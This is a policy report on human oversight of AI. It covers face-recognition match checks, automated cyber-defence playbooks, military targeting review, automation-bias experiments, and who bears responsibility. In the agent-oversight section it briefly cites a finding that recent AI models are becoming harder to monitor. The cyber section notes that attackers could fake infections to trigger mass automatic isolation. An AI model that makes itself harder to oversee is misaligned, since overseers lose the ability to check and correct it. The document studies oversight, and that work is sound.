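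The case for the exception is weak here because the woman is standing at a gate and a second look would take perhaps half a minute. It is stronger for a camera in a crowd, where a suspect may be out of sight before a second officer opens the image.

In December 2026 the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires neither the two-person check nor a single confirmation at this gate. The ban on live recognition by police does not protect the woman either, because it covers only publicly accessible places, and the Act's *Recital 19* excludes border control areas from these. According to the same recital, an airport can contain both kinds of space. If police moved the camera to the public arrivals hall and used it to find suspects, the ban and its exceptions would apply.

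### One officer in Britain, no fixed number in the United States

If a London camera produces the same match, one officer can confirm it. The officer may then question the person, check their identity and either let them go or, if there are legal grounds, arrest them. Under the EU rule, two people would have to confirm the match before the officer could question the person. The British approach has an advantage, because a short conversation can clear up a mistake that photographs cannot. But by then the person has already been stopped and may have been handcuffed.

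British courts have not treated the officer's check as a complete safeguard. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that people reviewed each match before anyone intervened, but the court said this did not fulfil the force's duty, because people also make mistakes when identifying someone.

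The two systems differ even more in whom the police may search for. London's watchlist can include people wanted for a wide range of reasons, whereas the EU bans live searches for suspects except in certain serious crimes. Having a second officer check each match does not fix a watchlist that is too broad, because both officers may correctly identify someone the police had no good reason to look for.

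The US Office of Management and Budget issued rules in April 2025 for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. These cover AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety, which would normally include a face match that leads to detention. Agencies had a year to introduce suitable human oversight, operator training and, where appropriate, timely human review of appeals. The rules do not set a number of reviewers, and they exempt national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing, whereas an EU border service needs a law to drop the second check.

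### Approval rules for automated cyber defence

The AI Act's oversight articles do not cover most cyber defence. The Act treats AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its explanatory notes exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. The American directive on autonomous weapons also excludes cyber tools. Defenders therefore rely mainly on technical guidance, which is usually advisory.

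Government cybersecurity guidance allows software to contain an attack by itself. In May 2025, Australia's signals intelligence agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several partners published advice on tools that respond to alerts by following a "playbook", a set of actions the organisation has chosen in advance, such as isolating an infected machine. The agencies warn that these tools do not replace human responders and can disrupt legitimate work if poorly configured. The US standards agency NIST revised its own advice on incidents in April 2025. That advice builds on a framework whose examples of containment include antivirus software that acts automatically and responders who select each action by hand.

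The advice is stricter for software that can affect the physical world. In December 2025 CISA and its partners published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines. They say people should remain responsible for safety, with a human in the loop for important decisions, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

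The agencies let each organisation decide what goes into its playbooks. Most cases can be settled by considering how much damage the attack will do while the software waits for an answer, and how completely staff can undo a mistake. Common responses might be divided on that basis as follows.

| Response | Harm from waiting | Harm from a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known malicious address | High | Low, since staff can unblock it in minutes | Software |
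| Isolate an office laptop | High | An hour or so of lost work | Software, with a review afterwards |
| Disable an administrator's account | High | May lock out the people fighting the attack | Software for a few minutes, then a person |
| Disconnect intensive-care monitors | Depends on the attack | A patient may come to harm | A person who knows the equipment |
| Erase a server | Low once it is isolated | Permanent loss of data and evidence | A person |

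The rule should depend on whether the consequences of an action are reversible, not just whether staff can reverse the action itself. A technician can reconnect a monitor in seconds, but that does not undo any harm to the patient while it was off. An analyst may also be the wrong person to approve disconnecting a monitor, because the decision depends on which patients rely on it, and a nurse on the ward knows that better.

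For the middle row, the software can suspend the account without prior approval for, say, 15 minutes and alert an analyst, who either extends the suspension or ends it. The organisation must also choose what happens if nobody responds. Restoring the account could let the attacker back in, while leaving it suspended would make the suspension permanent without anyone's approval. For an ordinary employee's account, continued suspension is probably safer, provided that the software keeps alerting someone more senior.

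Attackers could also exploit automatic isolation. Someone who knows how a hospital's software reacts could fake signs of infection on hundreds of machines so that the software disconnects them. Each isolation would be quick, reversible and allowed by the playbook, but together they could close the emergency department. A playbook therefore needs a limit on total isolations, such as 20 machines in an hour, above which the software must get a person's approval to disconnect more.

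## What a supervisor needs, and how supervisors perform

When the hospital's software reaches its limit of 20 isolations, it needs an analyst's approval to disconnect another machine. The analyst must be able to tell a real infection from a faked one, which takes time, evidence and training that a rule requiring approval may not provide.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) combine psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define when a person supervising an AI system is effective. They take the main purpose of supervision to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only under four conditions.

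1. Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it.
3. Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The researchers argue that moral responsibility also requires power, knowledge and self-control. The conditions that allow a supervisor to prevent harm are therefore nearly the same as those that make it fair to blame them for failing to. An officer who cannot see why software marked a house as a target is badly placed to stop a mistaken strike and cannot fairly be held responsible for it.

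Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge a supervisor needs, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts. An inspector needs conditions that are easier to check, and the five in the table cover most of the same requirements.

| Condition | What it protects | A sign that supervision is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Knowledge and, in extreme cases, power | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the file |
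| Access to the evidence behind the output | Knowledge | The screen shows a name and a score |
| The skill to judge that evidence | Knowledge | The reviewer has never seen the system make a mistake |
| The power to refuse | Power | A superior routinely reverses refusals |
| No penalty for refusing | Intentions | Refusals require a written report and approvals do not |

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a stop button that does not work, or a right to object in an office where nobody acts on objections. A penalty for refusing can also be easy to miss. Having to explain a decision may make people more careful, but the researchers warn that someone who must file a report after overriding the system may leave a bad output alone because they doubt they can justify the override. An organisation can avoid this by asking for reasons for a random sample of both approvals and refusals.

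Access to evidence is the hardest condition to meet in targeting. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that software which turns raw data into a finished target profile reduces the officer's approval to a "nominal input". To judge whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, the officer has to know what the person is doing at that moment, which a profile built from phone records and movement patterns may not show. Villar accepts tools that only display information for a person to assess. An officer who receives a recommendation can still assess the evidence if the video and intercepted messages appear beside it, but needs several minutes to go through them.

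The five conditions leave out attention, which no rule can guarantee. Sterz and colleagues describe someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. A reliable system makes this worse, because it is reasonable to look elsewhere when the machine is nearly always right. After months without trouble, people slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Shorter shifts and more varied work may help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that more satisfying work could also make supervisors more likely to want to do the job well.

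### The arithmetic of review

Time is the easiest condition to measure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, expresses the limit as a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the total time reviewers have in that period. If V × L is larger than C, some outputs get a hurried review or none.

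Suppose a system makes 600 recommendations a day, and 60 of them are wrong. These figures and the catch rates below are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Share of errors caught | Staff time a day | Wrong recommendations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | None | 60 |
| Six minutes each | 80% | 60 hours | 12 |
| 20 seconds each | 30% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 42 |
| Two independent reviewers | Half by each | Twice that of one reviewer | 15 |
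| Two reviewers, the second always following the first | Half by the first, none by the second | Twice that of one reviewer | 30 |

Reviewing 600 recommendations for six minutes each takes 60 hours, or seven to eight people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Three reviewers have 24 hours between them, enough for 240 recommendations. If all 600 arrive, they can spend less than two and a half minutes on each, or review 240 properly and approve the other 360 without proper review.

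The second reviewer halves the number of errors that get through, from 30 to 15, but only if that reviewer checks separately, as the EU's two-person rule for face matches requires.

Reviewers also refuse good recommendations. If they wrongly refuse one in ten of the 540 correct ones, the organisation loses 54 good recommendations a day. That may matter little when the recommendation is to question a passer-by, but matter a lot when it is to hit a rocket launcher that is about to fire.

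*Flow-by-Flow* also points out that an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers catch. In this example, reviewers log 48 errors a day with six-minute reviews and 18 with 20-second reviews. A manager comparing the two logs could conclude that the software has improved, when in fact the reviews have got worse.

There is real-world evidence that hurried experts become more lenient. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. According to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, they then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. Patent review is very different from war, but the examiners are trained professionals doing their ordinary work, unlike the participants in most laboratory studies.

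### Experiments on relying too much and too little

People with automation bias may follow a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. A supervisor has to avoid this and the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's good advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early test on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge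 makes people overconfident in AI. However, switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The participants were also members of the public, surveyed in 2022.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages count all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

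Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The young people from the public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they answered three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also taking a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, under conditions very different from approving strikes in the tenth hour of a shift.

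The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust, because the count seems to include rounds where the advice matched a cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to switch. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets are roughly all the easy rounds in which they received AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own judgement.

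*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study that also found strong aversion to military algorithms, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the output reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Rejecting a machine's output can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the USS Vincennes had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew rejected that output and shot the plane down. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) asked officers at two US war colleges what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Surveys of trust are less informative about supervisors' mistakes, because an officer who says they distrust AI may still miss its errors.

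#### Security analysts and planted errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for designing a review, which comes from cyber defence. It was done for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails. In the experiment, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without AI. A second saw the software's verdict and a short explanation. A third received the emails in the order the software had chosen, without knowing that AI was involved.

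The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one dangerous email falsely labeled "safe" and one harmless email falsely labeled "malicious", each with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the dangerous emails labeled safe, while analysts without AI missed 17% of them. For the harmless emails labeled malicious, the error rates were 54% with AI and 48% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysts seem to have checked emails labeled malicious about as carefully as they would have without the AI, but to have checked emails labeled safe less carefully.

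The AI also helped the analysts. Bono told those who saw its verdicts that about 95% of "safe" verdicts were correct. At that rate, about five of every 100 emails marked safe are dangerous. Based on the trial results, analysts with the AI would miss about two of those five and raise 13 false alarms, while analysts without it would miss about one and raise 33. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous email than to waste time on a harmless one.

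Bono concludes that the software should close emails it marks "safe" without human review, because analysts mostly agree with it and their time is better spent on the rest. Analysts working this way found up to 6.5 times as many dangerous emails per minute. But analysts who saw a false "safe" verdict still caught it 54% of the time, and without review all of these errors would be missed. A company with thousands of reported emails a week may accept that loss. In targeting, the equivalent would be to stop checking buildings that software has marked as free of civilians, which would be much harder to defend.

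#### Face matches

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested how well people spot false matches made by face recognition software, a skill that police and border officers use. With funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, they ran four commercial programs on a large set of photographs and picked out pairs of different people that the software wrongly matched. They then showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, three of which showed the same person.

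The volunteers caught more than 90% of the false matches that arose at the software's loosest setting, but only about 80% of those that remained at the strictest setting tested. A stricter setting removes the mistakes that are easy to spot and leaves pairs that look alike to people too. Among programs of similar accuracy, the volunteers' error rate at the strictest setting was nearly twice as high for some as for others, so an agency that compares only the software's accuracy may buy a product whose mistakes its officers are more likely to miss.

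The stricter setting is still safer overall. In a million comparisons between different people, the loosest setting would produce about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers as good as the volunteers would miss roughly 90 of them. A setting 100 times stricter would produce about ten false matches, and the same reviewers would miss about two.

The volunteers had advantages that officers often lack. The photographs were sharp, there was no time limit, and nobody told them what the software had decided. They tended to answer "different people", perhaps because most pairs were, and failed to recognise a third of the true matches. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better.

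#### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, is harder than comparing two photographs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checking agents' work missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organisation that judged the display by asking its users would have been misled. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

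Training can improve some of the skills supervisors need. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports that teaching 32 intelligence analysts about generative AI made them better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. This matters for supervision because an enemy can feed fake images to a targeting system. But the sample is small, and spotting fake images is only one part of judging a target.

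### Supervisors in real operations

Experiments can measure how often people catch errors, but they cannot reproduce the conditions of a war or a street patrol. Evidence from real operations usually comes to light because something went wrong, so nobody knows how many errors supervisors quietly caught.

#### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, including faults in the automated systems that tracked aircraft and classified them as friendly or hostile, and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

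Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set a minimum time for human decisions, uses a 2017 study by John Hawley to describe what the operators faced. In the first accident, which destroyed a British Tornado jet, the operator had less than ten seconds. The army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. In the second, the officer directing the battery ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. Hawley writes that the officer "either did not know that, or he did not remember".

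The human step that the army added after the first accident could make the system safer only if the officer understood what the order would set off. Training on that exact sequence might have helped an officer who thought the order was harmless, but more time would not have.

#### Face recognition in London and the United States

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray published the first independent review of the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition trials in July 2019. According to Computer Weekly, they observed a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to approach people the system had matched, even when the match was wrong. Citing a later publication by the same researchers, Green (2021) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

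Independent researchers made these observations, so they are stronger evidence than an allegation, but they concern a few trials with software that is now old. The force's recent figure of ten false alerts in a year suggests the software makes far fewer mistakes today. It does not show that officers have become better at noticing them, and the results of Edakoth and colleagues suggest the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

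In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to mistaken face matches by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Officers could have cleared her by comparing the footage with her, which required no special skill. These cases show that human review can fail in this way, but not how often it does, because no one has counted the false matches that officers rejected.

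#### Target review in Gaza and Iran

The claim that Lavender's targets were checked in 20 seconds comes from a source journalists interviewed, and remains an allegation. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, consider the early accounts of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Logs of the reviews could show how long the checks took, but none appear to be public.

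The two accounts imply different remedies. If reviewers had only seconds, they needed more time. But if commanders had decided that any target above a certain score was acceptable, the people who approved those targets were following policy, and more time would have changed little. Kahn and colleagues similarly fault the senior officers who write procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

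It is well documented that American forces used Maven at great speed in the 2026 war in Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the campaign also produced documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts had the ability and capacity to assess the software's recommendations. These accounts also do not establish whether the reviewers of the school that was struck could see how old its database entry was.

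The pace alone does not prove that review was nominal, because a large headquarters could have enough officers to spend several minutes on each target. Judging the review requires knowing how many people did it, what they could see and how often they refused, and the public accounts do not establish any of this.

### Green's argument that supervision can legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare. He argues that such policies can do harm even when officials follow them.

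1. Governments permit a doubtful algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. People do not reliably catch the algorithm's errors, and often override it when it is right.
3. The condition therefore leaves the original reason for doubt in place.
4. It reassures the public, however, and shifts accountability from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.
5. Such policies therefore make flawed systems easier to adopt without making them safer.

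Green's best example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, as long as the estimate did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the estimate. Green replies that such an estimate is useless if it never changes a sentence, and raises all the court's concerns if it does.

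In another case, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false face match. The police chief afterwards blamed the investigation rather than the face recognition, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If an officer reviewed 100 of its matches and caught 80% of the false ones, as the volunteers did in the strictest test by Edakoth and colleagues, about 19 false matches would still pass, along with at most four true ones. A fairly good reviewer cannot make such a system reliable, and a policy that relies on that review makes the system look safer than it is.

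Premise 2 is too broad to apply to all supervision. Untrained volunteers caught most false face matches, and security analysts caught more than half of the planted false "safe" verdicts even when they could see the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed, with operators identifying a machine's errors in some studies. But the argument requires only the weaker premise that officials assume supervision works without measuring it.

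Green also argues that even perfect supervision would not justify some systems. If it is wrong for the police to track everyone who walks down a street, it is still wrong even if every match is correct. A supervisor who removes errors would make such a system harder to oppose, because critics could no longer point to its mistakes.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed human role works, and then win public approval before using the system. He does not want algorithms to run without people. Armed forces could hardly publish all of this material for a targeting system, but they could still be required to produce the evidence.

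### Ways to make supervision real

Four measures could answer Green's argument, at least where using the system is acceptable in principle. Researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

#### Caps on volume

A cap would stop the software from sending reviewers more recommendations than they can handle. The unit with three reviewers would receive at most 240 a day, and its commander would have to find more reviewers to get 600. The commander would then know before the operation how many reviewers are needed for proper review, and reviewers would not have to hurry their approvals to keep up.

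The patent research indirectly supports a cap on daily reviews, but nobody seems to have tested one in a security operation. One objection is that enemies do not limit their attacks to fit the cap, and might even use decoys to use up the day's reviews. The software could therefore put imminent threats first, and the cap could exempt defensive systems that shoot down incoming munitions, as the model clause does.

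#### Test cases with known answers

An organisation can mix cases whose answers it already knows into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Bono's trial shows that this method can measure how analysts respond to false verdicts. The trial also found a weakness that the analysts' ordinary results would not have revealed.

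Twenty planted errors are usually enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of them, and should find about 16, from one who catches 30%, and should find about six. Distinguishing 80% from 70% takes hundreds of planted errors, so the results are better for judging a whole unit than for ranking its members.

It is less clear that planted cases make people more careful. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that training people on a system's mistakes helps them recognise such mistakes later, but training is different from testing people during live work. Planted cases also create a new danger in targeting, because a fake target that passes review could reach a weapon. The safest place for them is a separate copy of the system, though reviewers may then realise they are being tested.

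#### Forced delay and deciding first

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring autonomous weapons to give a person at least five seconds before attacking. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The five-second figure is based partly on research into how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. Drivers grasp little in under three seconds, and more time helps most up to about seven.

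The same paper argues that an operator with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, cannot process and override a recommendation. If so, the proposed five-second delay is too short. Judging whether a house is a lawful target is also harder than looking at a road. The group presents the delay as a bare minimum that works only alongside training and a good display.

A better-tested idea is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's advice. Green, and Sterz and colleagues, both cite experiments in which this improved decisions, although Sterz and colleagues add that people like such systems less. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared showing the AI's advice alongside the faces with showing it separately, and concluded that the right choice depends on the context.

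Having the officer decide before seeing the software's result suits a face match, because the officer can compare two photographs without knowing the software's score. It is harder to do when the software finds a target the officer would never have looked at otherwise. The officer could still view the raw images and record what is there before seeing the software's label, which would preserve the first answer if the final decision differed.

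#### A duty to show that the system adds value

Under Green's proposal, the agency must prove that its arrangement works before using it. The natural test is to give the same cases to people alone, the software alone, and the two together. If the combination does worse than the software alone, as has happened in some studies, the reviewers are causing more errors than they prevent. If it does worse than people alone, the agency can't justify using the software on grounds of accuracy, although it may still want the speed.

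Bono's trial shows that such comparisons are feasible with working professionals. The duty has only been proposed as a legal condition for using a system, and nobody appears to have measured its effects. For targeting software, the armed forces would have to run the comparison in exercises, using old cases in which investigators later established what was in the building. Some of these cases should involve an out-of-date database, because cases without that error would not show whether reviewers can catch it.

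## Who should supervise

A reviewer who misses an out-of-date database entry in such an exercise may not be the best person to fix the problem. Someone else is responsible for keeping the entry current, another office bought the software, and a commander decided how many targets to strike that day. The main candidates for supervising an AI-enabled operation are the operator, the commander, the legal adviser, the engineer or tester, the procurement authority that buys the system and the vendor that sells it. They differ in what they can see, what they can stop, when they act and what they can fairly be held responsible for.

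Most of the evidence is military, but police forces and cyber defence teams have the same roles under other names. For instance, the officer in the face recognition van is an operator, and the senior officer who authorises the deployment has the commander's role.

### The operator, the commander and the legal adviser

The operator has the best view of a single case. An officer who reviews a target in Maven sees its entry and any accompanying images and messages, and can refuse the target or sometimes abort the strike. The officer acts in the last minutes or seconds before a strike and usually cannot tell whether the same mistake appears in 50 other entries that morning. It is fair to hold operators responsible for checking the information on the screen carefully, but not for errors they cannot detect from it.

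A commander sees less of each target than an operator does but more of the operation, including how many targets arrive each hour, how many people review them and how often those reviewers reject one. An operator can stop one strike, but a commander can slow the whole campaign or take the software out of use. According to the Lieber Institute, the American position is that commanders set the parameters of a mission beforehand and operators monitor the weapon and intervene when required. A commander who sets the pace should also answer for the mistakes that reviewers predictably make at that pace.

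Legal advisers review new weapons before they reach the field and advise on targets during a campaign, though at 340 targets a day they can look closely only at the doubtful ones. They can usually object to a strike but not forbid it, because the decision belongs to the commander. Letting an adviser refer a disputed target to a higher commander and record the objection is probably better than giving the adviser a veto, since a commander could then treat the adviser's silence as permission and pass on the blame. The advice also depends on the accuracy of the target file. If the file describes a school as a barracks, the strike can be wrong even when the legal reasoning is faultless.

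### Command responsibility and its limit

Command responsibility makes military commanders criminally liable for some crimes they did not order. The doctrine has three main elements under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed an international crime, such as a war crime.
2. The commander knew about it or, in the circumstances, should have known.
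3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, or to have it investigated and punished.

The second element is hard to apply to an opaque system. A commander can ask a lieutenant why he shelled a village, and complaints about a brutal platoon alert its commander, but a machine learning system may produce no reason that anyone can check. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its AI rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), that it can be difficult or impossible to explain in human terms how such a system reached a particular decision. The ministry relies on testing instead, because tests can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody can explain an individual result.

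One workable reading of "should have known" may be that a commander should know how often the system was wrong in tests, what conditions the tests covered and what has gone wrong since. But a commander who knows that software mislabels one person in ten can expect about 100 mistakes in the next 1,000 labels without knowing which labels will be wrong. It is unsettled whether a court would treat that knowledge as notice of a crime.

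The first element may be a bigger obstacle. Software cannot commit a crime, and an honest mistake is generally not a war crime. If the operator sincerely believed the school was a barracks, the operator committed no crime for which the commander could be responsible. A prosecutor could look at the commander's own order instead, but would have to prove intent or, on some readings of the law, recklessness. Military discipline has a lower threshold. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty through neglect.

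Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) describes a system that recommends attacking a hospital because it has labelled the building a command centre. The commander, the analyst and the programmer each have a plausible excuse. The commander was short of time and saw a confidence score of almost 100%. The analyst had no access to the millions of data points behind the label. The programmer had written the algorithm months or years earlier with no particular operation in mind.

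### The moral crumple zone

When everyone has an excuse, the blame tends to fall on whoever touched the controls last. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", and the John S. McCain's crew were in it after the collision. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the human operator. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that height had to take over within seconds. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

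Small Wars Journal calls the military version "accountability by default", meaning that the law puts the whole burden on the final operator, even one who lacked the time or information to contest the machine's recommendation. Under command responsibility, a commander may escape liability because they did not know enough, while in the crumple zone an operator who knew even less takes the blame for pressing the button.

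The idea can also excuse too much. An operator who had ten minutes and a clear photograph of a playground, but still approved the strike, is not a crumple zone. Responsibility depends on whether the person could have prevented the harm with the time, information and authority they had. An organisation can settle much of this beforehand by writing down what the person in each role will see and can stop. The British rules partly do this by requiring a statement, for every agreed context of use, of where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. They also require a review of both if the context changes.

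### People who act before the operation

Engineers and testers rarely see a strike, but they know how the system behaves over thousands of cases and which kinds of image cause it to make errors. They can refuse to certify it or insist on a limit, such as no use in towns. The British rules require developers to set aside some data so that a separate team can verify the model, and to tell the person who owns the risk about any failure they cannot design out. It is fair to hold testers responsible for honest results, but only for the conditions they tested. A commander who uses software in a city after it was tested in a desert takes responsibility for the risk of that change.

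Procurement officials see the contract, the costs and the test reports. They can refuse to buy a system, or require the vendor to supply logs and connect the system to other databases. They have the most power before they sign the contract, and lose much of it once units depend on the system. They answer to ministers, auditors and legislators for whether the system was fit for purpose. Their mistakes are easy to overlook because the harm may come years later and in another department.

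### How armed forces divide the work

NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a report on human control of military AI on 14 January 2026, according to the trade publication GovConExec. It belongs to the line of research that Boardman and McNeish draw on. Its main idea, as summarised by Nordic Defence Sector, is that meaningful human control has to come from a whole system of people and technology at different phases of the AI's life, rather than being a feature of a machine. The report lists 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to measures of an operator's awareness and training for whole organisations. Its "holistic bowtie model" connects the individual with the system, the organisation and society.

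The NATO model makes it difficult to treat the operator as the only safeguard. But the researchers stress that no solution fits every case, and a list of 17 methods does not specify who in an armed force must carry out each one. An organisation could adopt a dozen of them and still have nobody required to act when a warning appears.

Under Britain's defence rules, the behaviour of an AI system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator". The officials above the operator must identify a person responsible for each thing that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Every major defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and UK Defence Journal reports that all have now appointed one. When a system moves from development to operations, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept its risk. The organisations' executive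 boards send a yearly statement of assurance, backed by evidence, to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the most senior civil servants in the Ministry of Defence. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The level of approval depends on how serious the ethical risk is.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
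|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

One weakness of this approach is that officials base the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If a project team lists human review as a safeguard and assumes that it works, the rating falls and a more junior person approves the system. Ben Green's objection to supervision that exists only on paper applies here. Counting review as a safeguard only after measuring how many errors it catches would fix this. The ministry also describes the rules as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development in 2024.

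On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. The planners want powers over acquisition and "service-like authorities", the kind that the army or navy has. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

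A single commander with influence over both buying and using autonomous weapons could not blame a failure on another office's purchase. That is an advantage over dividing responsibility among six offices. The danger is that the same headquarters would have to field weapons quickly and also stop the ones that are not ready. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems, and the milestones Vincent reports include no date for deciding who will supervise the systems. Senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 would provide an outside check on some of these weapons, unless the pending update changes those reviews. Congress could also keep the testers outside the command, so their careers do not depend on the officer who wants the weapon.

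### The vendor's veto

A vendor knows its model better than the customer does, but rarely sees how the customer uses it in an operation. Anthropic and the Pentagon are in dispute over whether a vendor should be able to limit that use.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that nobody would use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". The dispute was therefore about lawful uses that the company considers unsafe or wrong. Autonomous weapons are the clearest example, because American policy permits them.

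After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The company challenged both designations, with opposite results so far.

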